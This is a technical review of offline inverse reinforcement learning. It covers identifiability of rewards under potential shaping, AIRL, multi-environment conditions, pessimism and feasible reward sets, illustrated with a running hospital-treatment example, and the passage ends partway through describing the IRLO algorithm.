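# Offline inverse reinforcement learning from fixed demonstration datasets

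## Inferring a reward from a fixed log of decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a decision-maker was trying to achieve from a record of its decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. In offline IRL, the analyst has only a fixed log and can neither try an action to see what follows nor ask the decision-maker about a choice.

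In a hospital doctor's treatment records, for example, each entry holds the patient's condition, the treatment the doctor chose, and the patient's condition a few hours later. The records don't show how much the doctor valued a faster recovery, or how much risk to the kidneys she would accept to get it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists physicians' treatment decisions among the typical applications, where the aim is to quantify trade-offs between risk and benefit. The offline restriction is also hard to avoid in medicine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the forward problem, rules out treating patients with a partly trained policy and adds that using even a fully trained one would be difficult for clinicians.

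### The formal model

According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the most popular model of the decision-maker by far is the Markov decision process (MDP),

$$M=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,\nu_0,r,\gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states (patient conditions) and $\mathcal A$ the set of actions (treatments). $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that treatment $a$ in condition $s$ leads to condition $s'$, and $\nu_0$ is the distribution of conditions at admission. The reward is $r(s,a)$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The model assumes that the current state and action carry everything relevant to what comes next. A hospital chart rarely does, and the tutorial suggests that a partially observed version may suit medicine better. The log itself is a set of triples, with the reward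 missing:

$$\mathcal D=\{(s_i,a_i,s_i')\}_{i=1}^N .$$

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Its Q-function,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow }\pi\Big],$$

is the discounted reward to expect from giving treatment $a$ now and following $\pi$ from the next decision on. The policy's occupancy measure,

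$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),$$

is the discounted share of decisions in which the policy gives treatment $a$ to a patient in condition $s$. A policy's expected return is the reward weighted by this measure, $\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, so comparing two policies under a candidate reward comes down to comparing where they go.

Real experts are inconsistent, and a model of strict optimality breaks at the first odd choice. The standard repair is the soft-optimal policy, which maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness (entropy):

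$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones. With two treatments whose soft Q-values differ by 1, the doctor picks the better one about 73% of the time; with a gap of 3, about 95%. The Q in this formula obeys the soft Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

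The value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the condition it leads to. The log-sum-exp approximates the highest Q-value in that condition, exceeding it by at most $\log|\mathcal A|$.

Economists derived the same equations from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the best option but her payoffs include random shocks that only she observes. Kang proves that the two models produce the same distribution of logs when the shocks are independent and have a suitable form. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the data whether a doctor's unusual choice was a mistake or a response to something missing from the chart.

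### The objective, and the term that needs rollouts

Maximum-entropy IRL turns this model into an optimization problem. In the form that Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, give, it is

$$\min_{r}\Big(\max_{\pi}\ \alpha H(\pi)+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}[r(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}[r(s,a)]+\psi(r),$$

where $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, $H(\pi)=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ is the policy's entropy, $\alpha$ sets the weight on it, and $\psi$ is a penalty that restrains the reward. For a candidate reward, the inner maximization finds the policy that does best under it; with $\alpha=1$ that is the soft-optimal policy above. The next term subtracts the score that the doctor's own behaviour earns. The outer minimization then looks for a reward under which the best policy outscores the doctor by as little as possible.

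The trouble for offline work sits in $\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[r]$. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make it easy to see. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, the features being things like drug dose or blood pressure. Leaving the penalty $\psi$ aside, the gradient with respect to the weights is

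$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The analyst can estimate the expert's feature expectations, on the right, by averaging over the log. To estimate those of the current policy $\pi$, on the left, the analyst must either know $P$ or run $\pi$ in the environment and record the states it visits. Every change to $\theta$ changes $\pi$, so the second option requires new rollouts each round.

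The offline setting rules out these rollouts. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual loop needs them both to learn a policy for the current reward and to adjust the reward to separate that policy's trajectories from the expert's. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) raises the same objection to maximum-entropy IRL and its adversarial descendant, AIRL. One solution is to fit a dynamics model to the log and roll the policy out inside the model. Another is to reformulate the problem so that logged transitions suffice, as in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), whose algorithm uses neither the environment nor model rollouts during training.

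Gleave and Toyer also prove that, for a linear reward, following this gradient is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the expert's actions. So the objective measures fit to logged behaviour. Their proof assumes that the demonstrations follow the true transition probabilities exactly, which a finite log does only approximately.

### Whose decisions are in the log

Some methods work from expert data alone. In Kang's set-up, a single expert policy generates every triple. Under the soft-optimal model, each treatment has a positive probability in every state the expert reaches, so an infinite log would contain every treatment in each of those states. A real log may contain three instances of a treatment, or none, and it has no data from states that this doctor's patients never reached.

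Other methods add auxiliary data, which are logged transitions from other and often worse policies. Yue and colleagues define offline IRL this way, with a small expert set and a larger, more diverse one. In the hospital, the second set might hold trainees' decisions. These records help estimate $P$ because they include the consequences of treatments the expert avoids. They are not evidence of the expert's preferences, and an algorithm that treated them as demonstrations would infer the trainees' reward. When a method with auxiliary data outperforms one without, the extra records may be the reason.

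### Imitating, explaining, optimizing

People want an inferred reward for different purposes, and a method can succeed at one while failing at another.

The goal of imitation is a policy that behaves like the expert, so the reward is only an intermediate step and perhaps an unnecessary one. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a cost function (a reward with the sign flipped) for this goal. They proved that unregularized maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, and they built a method that tries to match that measure directly.

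Explaining a decision-maker's choices requires recovering the reward itself, such as how much kidney risk a doctor actually accepts for a faster recovery. Success is hard to measure because, as Arora and Doshi observe, numerical distance from the true reward can mislead. Rescaling a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behaviour. They prefer to compare the value of the expert's policy with that of the policy learned from the inferred reward, scoring both under the true reward, which must therefore be known.

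Optimizing a new policy is the most demanding use of an inferred reward, because the new policy will visit states that the expert did not, and the reward has to be right there too. Researchers hope that a reward transfers better than a policy, an idea Arora and Doshi trace to Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 1998. For example, if a new drug changes how patients respond, the old treatment rule may be useless while the doctor's goals still apply.

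### Coverage and pessimism in a small example

A new policy reaches a different mix of states and actions from the one in the log. This is distribution shift, and Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with the smallest constant $C^\pi$ satisfying

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^\pi\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. A value of 1 means that the data match the policy's own behaviour; if the policy goes where the data have no coverage at all, no finite constant works.

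Their simplest example has one state, and for now the log includes rewards. Treatment A always pays 1/2. Treatment B pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so A is better. Suppose the log has 499 uses of A and one use of B, which paid 1. B then has the higher average in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that more data does not always fix this failure. Even if the best action fills over 90% of the log, there are cases in which picking the action with the highest average earns almost 0.3 less than the best action, on a scale from 0 to 1, however long the log is.

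Pessimism corrects this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the count $N(a)$ grows. One version of theirs is

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

with $\delta$ a small probability of error. Setting $\delta=1/500$, the penalty is about 0.09 for A and 1.95 for B. The scores become 0.41 and −0.95, and A wins. There is a price, since a rare treatment that really is better gets the same penalty.

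When the doctor faced a choice and almost never picked B, the soft-optimal model treats her choices as evidence against B. The danger in IRL instead comes from conditions she never met, where the log has no choices to learn from and the reward depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. Yue and colleagues call this the reward extrapolation error. They again respond with pessimism, this time applied to the reward itself. More computation does not supply the missing choices because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes, an offline learner cannot explore behaviour that the demonstrations lack.

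### Behaviour cloning as the baseline

The simplest way to use expert data is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. It maximizes $\sum_i\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ over policies $\pi$. It needs no reward, rollouts or dynamics model, so it works offline without modification.

Behavioral cloning has a poor reputation for long tasks. Ross and colleagues (2011) analyzed a clone that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states the expert visits, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeats their analysis. One error can lead to unfamiliar states and further errors, so the worst-case number of mistakes over $H$ decisions grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the expert can label the states the learner reaches, the number grows as $H\epsilon$. For 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 mistakes without those labels and 0.1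 with them.

With good expert data, though, cloning is hard to outperform. In the one-state example, copying the most frequent treatment picks A without using any reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that cloning's error falls exponentially with the size of the log as long as the best action makes up more than half of it. If the share is below half, cloning can fail completely. Off-policy corrections let occupancy-matching methods run on logged data, but a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, cited by Kang, found that differences in network architecture and regularization could entirely account for these methods' gains over a strong clone. Cloning also ignores auxiliary data, as Jarboui and Perchet object, so an IRL method that has such data and still performs worse than a clone offers no advantage for imitation.

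The cloning baseline also shows that a reward can fit the demonstrations well without explaining them. Any cloned policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal under the reward $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, since every state then has soft value zero and the soft Bellman equation holds with $Q=r$. This reward predicts the doctor's choices exactly as well as the clone does, but it does not separately represent concern for the kidneys or recovery time.

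### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can establish that a reward is recoverable, or that a policy's loss stays below some bound, for every problem that meets the stated conditions. These may require independent samples, a finite $C^\pi$, or advance knowledge of the reward for one action in every state, and a hospital log is not guaranteed to meet them.

In simulation, the researcher wrote the reward and can therefore make the value comparison that Arora and Doshi recommend. But the researcher also chose how the simulated expert behaves. If a method succeeds with an expert built to be soft-optimal, that is weak evidence that it will work with doctors who are not.

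A reuse test checks an inferred reward by training a new policy on it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* describes such a test in a simulated maze and a simulated robot kitchen, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the policy and the original environment's score to evaluate it. This can catch reward exploitation, where a policy scores highly on the inferred reward by reaching places where that reward is wrong. Passing the test shows that the reward was safe to optimize in that environment with that algorithm, but not that it is the expert's own reward, because quite different rewards can lead to equally good policies.

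Of these sources, only hospital records contain decisions by real clinicians. Researchers can use them to test how well a model predicts held-out treatment decisions and whether the inferred trade-offs are consistent across patient groups. However, the records provide no true reward to compare against and no outcomes for treatments that clinicians did not give.

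## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

Suppose the hospital log records every treatment in every condition infinitely often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that counting then gives the doctor's policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities $P$ exactly, with no sampling error or gaps in coverage. The remaining problem is algebraic, which is to find the rewards that make $\pi$ soft-optimal given $P$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. A whole family of rewards does so, and the optimal treatments under them can differ once patients respond differently from those in the log.

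### Potential shaping

Take a reward $r$ with soft Q-function $Q$, and any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential. Define a shaped reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[\Phi(s')].$$

Its soft Q-function is $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. To check, put $\tilde Q$ into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. Adding $\Phi(s')$ to every Q-value in state $s'$ raises the log-sum-exp there by exactly $\Phi(s')$, so

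$$\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}+\Phi(s')\Big]
= r(s,a)+\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big]=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s).$$

The equation has only one bounded solution, because each application of its right-hand side shrinks the gap between two candidate Q-functions by a factor of $\gamma$. In the policy formula, $e^{\Phi(s)}$ cancels between the numerator and denominator. The two rewards therefore produce the same policy and the same logged data.

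The converse also holds. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy with positive probabilities and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value:

$$r_v(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')].$$

Two rewards that explain the same policy can thus differ only by potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to the difference between their value functions. Kang credits the same result for dynamic discrete choice models to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The feasible reward set is exactly this shaping family, and its member with $v=0$ is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which merely restates a behaviour clone.

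Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 conditions and 5 treatments, the reward has 500 entries. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers because the probabilities in each condition sum to 1, which leaves one number per condition undetermined.

Inferring even this much requires assuming that the doctor follows the soft-optimal model with a known entropy weight. A doctor with twice the reward and twice the entropy weight would act identically, so the reward's scale depends on the assumed weight. A strictly optimal doctor's behaviour would reveal even less, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

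An algorithm that returns a single reward selects one $\Phi$, even if the analyst did not intend it to. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) list the usual selection methods, including feature matching, maximum margin and maximum causal entropy, and note that none guarantees the true reward.

### What happens under new dynamics

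Let $\Phi$ be 10 for a stable patient and 0 for an unstable one, with $\gamma=0.9$. In the hospital that produced the log, treatment stabilizes 80% of unstable patients, so the shaped reward for treating an unstable patient is $0.9\times0.8\times10=7.2$ lower than the true reward. The doctor's behaviour stays the same because shaping also raises the value of the stable state by 10, and the discounted 80% chance of reaching that state adds back the 7.2.

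At a second hospital, treatment stabilizes only 50% of patients. The chance of a stable patient now adds back $0.9\times0.5\times10=4.5$, but the reward still subtracts the old 7.2, so treatment gets a spurious penalty of 2.7.

This is a large error for a soft-optimal policy. Suppose waiting works equally well in both hospitals and the choice arises only once per patient. The error then divides the odds of treating by $e^{2.7}$, or about 15. If a doctor at the second hospital would treat 90% of these patients under the true reward, the doctor would treat 38% under the shaped reward. With $\Phi=-10$, the error becomes +2.7 and the policy overtreats. Held-out records from the first hospital cannot reveal either mistake, because all these rewards imply the same choice probabilities there.

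The error comes from averaging over outcomes. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment if the shaping term depends on the next state that actually occurs. A reward of the form $r(s,a)$ cannot depend on the next state, so it includes the shaping term as an average over the first hospital's outcomes. The reward therefore still reflects that hospital's 80% success rate when it is used elsewhere.

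### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually make the reward identifiable by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Kang's example is Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the analyst specifies the replacement cost in advance. Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$, with $r(s,a_s)=0$, and let $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. Kang proves that the policy and the dynamics then determine the whole reward.

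1. The soft-optimal formula gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The policy therefore reveals every difference between Q-values in the same state: $Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_s)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$.
2. At the anchor the soft Bellman equation has no reward term, so $Q(s,a_s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_s]$. Combining this with the formula from step 1 gives
$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_s].$$
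Only $V$ is unknown here, and the equation has a single bounded solution, again because its right-hand side shrinks differences by $\gamma$.
3. With $V$ in hand, $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$.

Several estimators build on this result. Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right as long as the dynamics stay as they were in the log. If the anchor's true reward differs from the declared value, the procedure returns a shaped reward, which can lead to the wrong policy when the dynamics change.

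If the analyst sets the reward of waiting to zero in every state, the result can mislead at a second hospital. Suppose a stable patient is actually worth 1 per period and stays stable without treatment, while an unstable patient is worth 0 and stays unstable without treatment. Making the reward of waiting zero for stable patients requires $1+\Phi-0.9\,\Phi=0$, so $\Phi=-10$ for them. The procedure then credits the act of treating with the value of becoming stable, and this credit is 7.2 whether or not the treatment works. At the second hospital the right credit would be 4.5, so treatment looks 2.7 better than it is. An assumed reward is safe to use under new dynamics only if it is correct, or wrong by the same constant in every state.

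### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another restriction lets the reward depend on the patient's condition but not on the treatment. A potential can then go undetected only if the average of $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every treatment in each condition; otherwise the shaped reward would vary with the treatment. Cao and colleagues show that the data determine such a reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only potentials with this property. With two conditions, stable and unstable, this holds if treating and waiting stabilize different shares of patients.

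Inferring values from behaviour is harder when patients can be in more conditions. Suppose an operation leaves a patient in good or bad health with equal probability, while waiting always leaves her in fair health, whatever her current condition. One doctor is indifferent among the three outcomes. Another values good health at +1, fair at 0 and bad at −1. Both operate half the time, because operating and waiting have the same average value for each of them, so the log of their decisions can't distinguish them. In a hospital where the operation succeeds 80% of the time, the indifferent doctor would still operate on 50% of patients, but the other would operate on about 63%, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$.

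Data can refute the state-only restriction, which gives it one advantage over an anchor. With 5 treatments and 100 conditions, Cao and colleagues' test amounts to 400 equations in 100 unknowns, and most policies will not satisfy them. But a doctor may well care about the treatment itself. If she dislikes a drug's toxicity, the state has to record that toxicity, or the method will wrongly attribute her reluctance to a dislike of the conditions that follow.

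### When adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) tries to learn the split between reward and potential. In this method, from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a classifier learns to distinguish expert transitions from those of the current policy, and the policy trains to make the two indistinguishable. The classifier's probability that a transition came from the expert is

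$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

AIRL is meant to learn the reward in $g$ and the shaping in $h$. If training reaches its ideal end point, the policy equals the expert's and $D=1/2$ everywhere, so $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. As Kang points out, this is only the log probability that the expert chooses $a$ in $s$, which a good clone already supplies. Anything AIRL adds to cloning must therefore come from the form of $f$.

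Kang works out when the form is enough. Assume that the true reward depends only on the state and that each treatment has one certain outcome, $s'=T(s,a)$. Since $\log\pi=Q-V$, the end point satisfies

$$g(s)+\gamma h(T(s,a))-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(T(s,a))-V(s).$$

Let $\Delta=h-V$. If two treatments lead from $s$ to different conditions $x$ and $y$, subtracting their equations gives $\Delta(x)=\Delta(y)$. When chains of such pairs link all the conditions, $\Delta$ is a constant $c$ and $g(s)=r(s)+(1-\gamma)c$, so AIRL recovers the reward up to an additive constant.

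This argument depends on each of its assumptions. If $g$ may depend on the action, all the shaped rewards become possible solutions again. If the links split the conditions into separate groups, each group can have its own constant. If training stops short of the ideal end point, $f$ depends on the state of the policy and classifier at that point. And if treatments have uncertain outcomes, $f$ varies with the next state but its target, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, does not, so the two may never match.

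A later variant of AIRL removes the mismatch by replacing $h(s')$ with its average under a learned dynamics model. The reward still cannot be identified in the operation example, where two different state-only rewards fit even though good, fair and bad health are all linked. The 2017 paper stated its theorem in terms of links between states, and Cao and colleagues found its treatment of actions too imprecise to guarantee the result. Their correction requires either deterministic outcomes or at least as many treatments with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states. The example fails the second condition because it has two treatments and three possible next states.

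*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where the states are linked and AIRL fails. It proposes a different condition, that $P-I$ has rank $|\mathcal S|-1$, and calls this highly feasible in practice. If $P$ is the transition matrix under one fixed policy, the condition does not look sufficient for soft-optimal experts. In the operation example, it holds for any mix of operating and waiting, yet the two doctors remain indistinguishable.

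### Data from several environments

Variation in the dynamics can do what restrictions on the reward do. Suppose doctors in two hospitals share a reward but face different transition probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$. Each policy yields its own formula for the reward, and the two must agree for every condition and treatment:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_{P_1}[V_1(s')]=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_{P_2}[V_2(s')].$$

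These are $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ linear equations in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure case in terms of reward shaping. The ambiguity remains if some non-trivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same way in both.

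In the running example, no such pair exists. Assume again that stable patients stay stable and that unstable patients do not recover without treatment. The equations for these cases imply that the two hospitals have equal potentials. The shaping term for treatment is then proportional to 0.8 in one hospital and 0.5 in the other, and these terms can match only if $\Phi$ is the same for stable and unstable patients.

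Rolland and colleagues turn the requirement into a test that an analyst can run. Let $P_a^i$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1.$$

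In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, the number required. Two experts with different discount factors in the same environment can also suffice. According to Cao and colleagues, a deadline can suffice too if the reward is the same every day and the analyst knows the reward at the end, because the way the doctor's choices change as the deadline nears can reveal the rest.

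When the dynamics are estimated, the rank alone is misleading, because small errors can turn a deficient matrix into a full-rank one. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. For 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about $2.8\,\epsilon$. Hospitals that differ only slightly will fail this test unless the data are plentiful. The theorem also assumes that the doctors share a reward. If one hospital's staff are more cautious, the method may attribute their caution to the dynamics.

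Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. Rolland and colleagues prove this whenever the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the agent's actions, such as a patient's age. Adding any function of age to the reward leaves the doctor's choices the same in every hospital, because no treatment changes how old the patient will be.

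This also shows why a reward can transfer without being fully known. The unknown function of age is harmless in any environment where the doctor cannot affect age. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two environments yields an optimal policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. They tested this on a model of company investment with 400 states, where productivity evolves on its own. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the condition for transfer to a much more volatile economy still held. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the data determined the weights exactly. To use such a restriction in a hospital, the analyst would have to know the right features beforehand.

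### Choosing the environments

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, it matters which environments the expert gives them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can choose from a fixed set of environments. The learner first cycles through all of them, then repeatedly picks the one where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

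For a reward linear in known features, after $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, they bound the loss in a new environment $P$ by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right)+O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\right).$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that the available environments can reveal together, $d_\star$ also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward weights. More data shrinks the left-hand term but not the right-hand term, where $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much good behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. The bound assumes a long enough warm-up and a moderate number of demonstrations per round.

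The experiments used small simulated problems and experts that were soft-optimal by construction. In one, the learners saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten unevenly varied environments, and Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The two-phase method had a worst loss of 0.136, compared with 0.196 for simple rotation. IRL from a single environment had a loss of 0.244, higher than behaviour cloning at 0.200, so a reward with unresolved shaping transferred worse than a plain copy of the policy. Skipping the warm-up gave the lowest loss, 0.126, although the proof requires a warm-up. In a separate test on mazes, the learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where an expert's random wandering reveals that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

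Villin and colleagues also relax the assumption that the expert is optimal. If a slightly wrong reward explains her behaviour in every environment, the bound gains a term proportional to her suboptimality, and more demonstrations cannot remove that term.

A fixed log rules out this kind of back-and-forth, but a variant of the method selects all the environments in advance. It replaces the running reward estimate with zero, so it needs no expert data to choose them. With zero reward, the soft-optimal policy picks actions uniformly. The bound on how much remains to be learned still falls roughly as $1/n$, but it contains the factor $e^{2RB_\theta}$, where $R$ grows with the square of the number of decisions per demonstration. For ten decisions, with features, weights and temperature all scaled to 1, that factor is $e^{220}$, which makes the bound far too large to be useful for a real dataset.

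The underlying calculation is more practical than the bound because the reward directions an environment can reveal depend on its dynamics and the chosen features, not on the true reward. An analyst with logs from several hospitals and a good model of a new one can therefore check, before fitting any reward, whether decisions at the new hospital depend on reward directions that cannot be identified from the logs.

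## Mathematical results on missing states and actions

Real demonstration datasets leave out some states entirely, and leave out some actions in the states they do include. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) worked out what an analyst can still conclude about the reward from such data.

In their model, unlike the soft-optimal one, each patient's care lasts $H$ decisions with no discounting, and the doctor always picks a treatment at least as good as every alternative. The feasible reward set therefore comes from inequalities, which rule out less than the soft-optimal equations did and always allow the zero reward. The log contains expert data from the doctor and auxiliary data from a second policy $\pi^b$, which may be the doctor's own. In every condition the doctor reaches, $\pi^b$ has some chance of choosing the treatment she would.

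### Optimal everywhere, or only where the expert goes

The older definition, from 2021, counts a reward as feasible only if the doctor's policy $\pi^E$ is optimal in every condition at every decision:

$$Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,\pi_h^E(s))\ \ge\ Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a)\quad\text{for all }s,a,h.$$

No offline method can learn this set in general. If the doctor's patients never reach some condition, the log doesn't show what she would do there, and the set depends on it. An analyst could keep only the rewards that remain feasible whatever she would do, but that leaves very few. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if at least one condition is missing from the log at each decision, any remaining reward must assign the same amount to the doctor's treatment in every logged condition from the second decision onwards. Such a reward can't represent a preference for being healthy over being ill.

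Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask for less. Writing $J(\pi;p,r)$ for the expected total reward from admission under transition probabilities $p$, they define the feasible reward set as

$$\mathcal R_p=\{r:\ J(\pi^E;p,r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;p,r)\}.$$

This is equivalent to requiring that the doctor's treatment be best in the conditions she reaches. Her choices in other conditions don't affect the requirement, because a policy that copies her never reaches those conditions.

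### One treatment that nobody tried

The new set still cannot be learned offline, because it depends on the effects of untried treatments. A three-state example adapted from a proof in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) illustrates this. A doctor gives every arriving patient treatment A, which always leads to partial recovery. Treatment B would lead to full recovery with probability $q$ and to partial recovery otherwise, but nobody has used it. The doctor then makes one more decision, whose reward depends only on the patient's condition.

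Let $c$ be the immediate cost of B compared with A, such as worse side effects, and let $g$ be how much more the doctor values full recovery than partial. Choosing A is optimal exactly when

$$c\ \ge\ q\,g.$$

The reward with $c=0$ and $g=1$ explains the doctor's behaviour if B never works, but contradicts it if B sometimes works. The log is identical in both cases, however many patients it contains.

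Lazzati and colleagues' answer is to consider every $p'$ that agrees with the true dynamics wherever the log has coverage, and to take the intersection and the union of the resulting sets:

$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'},\qquad \mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'},\qquad \mathcal R^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal R_p\subseteq\mathcal R^{\cup}.$$

In the example, the intersection contains the rewards with $c\ge\max(0,g)$, and the union contains those with $c\ge\min(0,g)$. Suppose $g=1$. If B costs at least as much as full recovery is worth, the doctor is right to avoid it however well it works. If B costs less than A, avoiding it is a mistake even if it never works. For any cost between 0 and 1, whether the doctor is right to avoid B depends on $q$.

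No learnable set can improve on these bounds. A method that returned a larger subset would have to include some reward that is infeasible under some dynamics $p'$ consistent with the log. If $p'$ were the true dynamics, the method would return the same subset from the same log and wrongly include that reward. A similar argument applies to the superset. The two bounds are equal when the log covers every state and action, or when the only gaps are in states that no policy can reach.

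### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets. The simpler one, IRLO, treats its estimates as exact.

1. From the expert data, it lists the conditions that the doctor's patients reached at each decision and the treatment she gave. One record per condition is enough, since she always makes the same choice.
2. From the auxiliary data, it lists every combination of condition, treatment and decision number that occurs. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, $\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)=N_h(s,a,s')/N_h(s,a)$.
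3. It forms the intersection and the union with $\hat p$ fixed on those combinations and the dynamics left free on all others.

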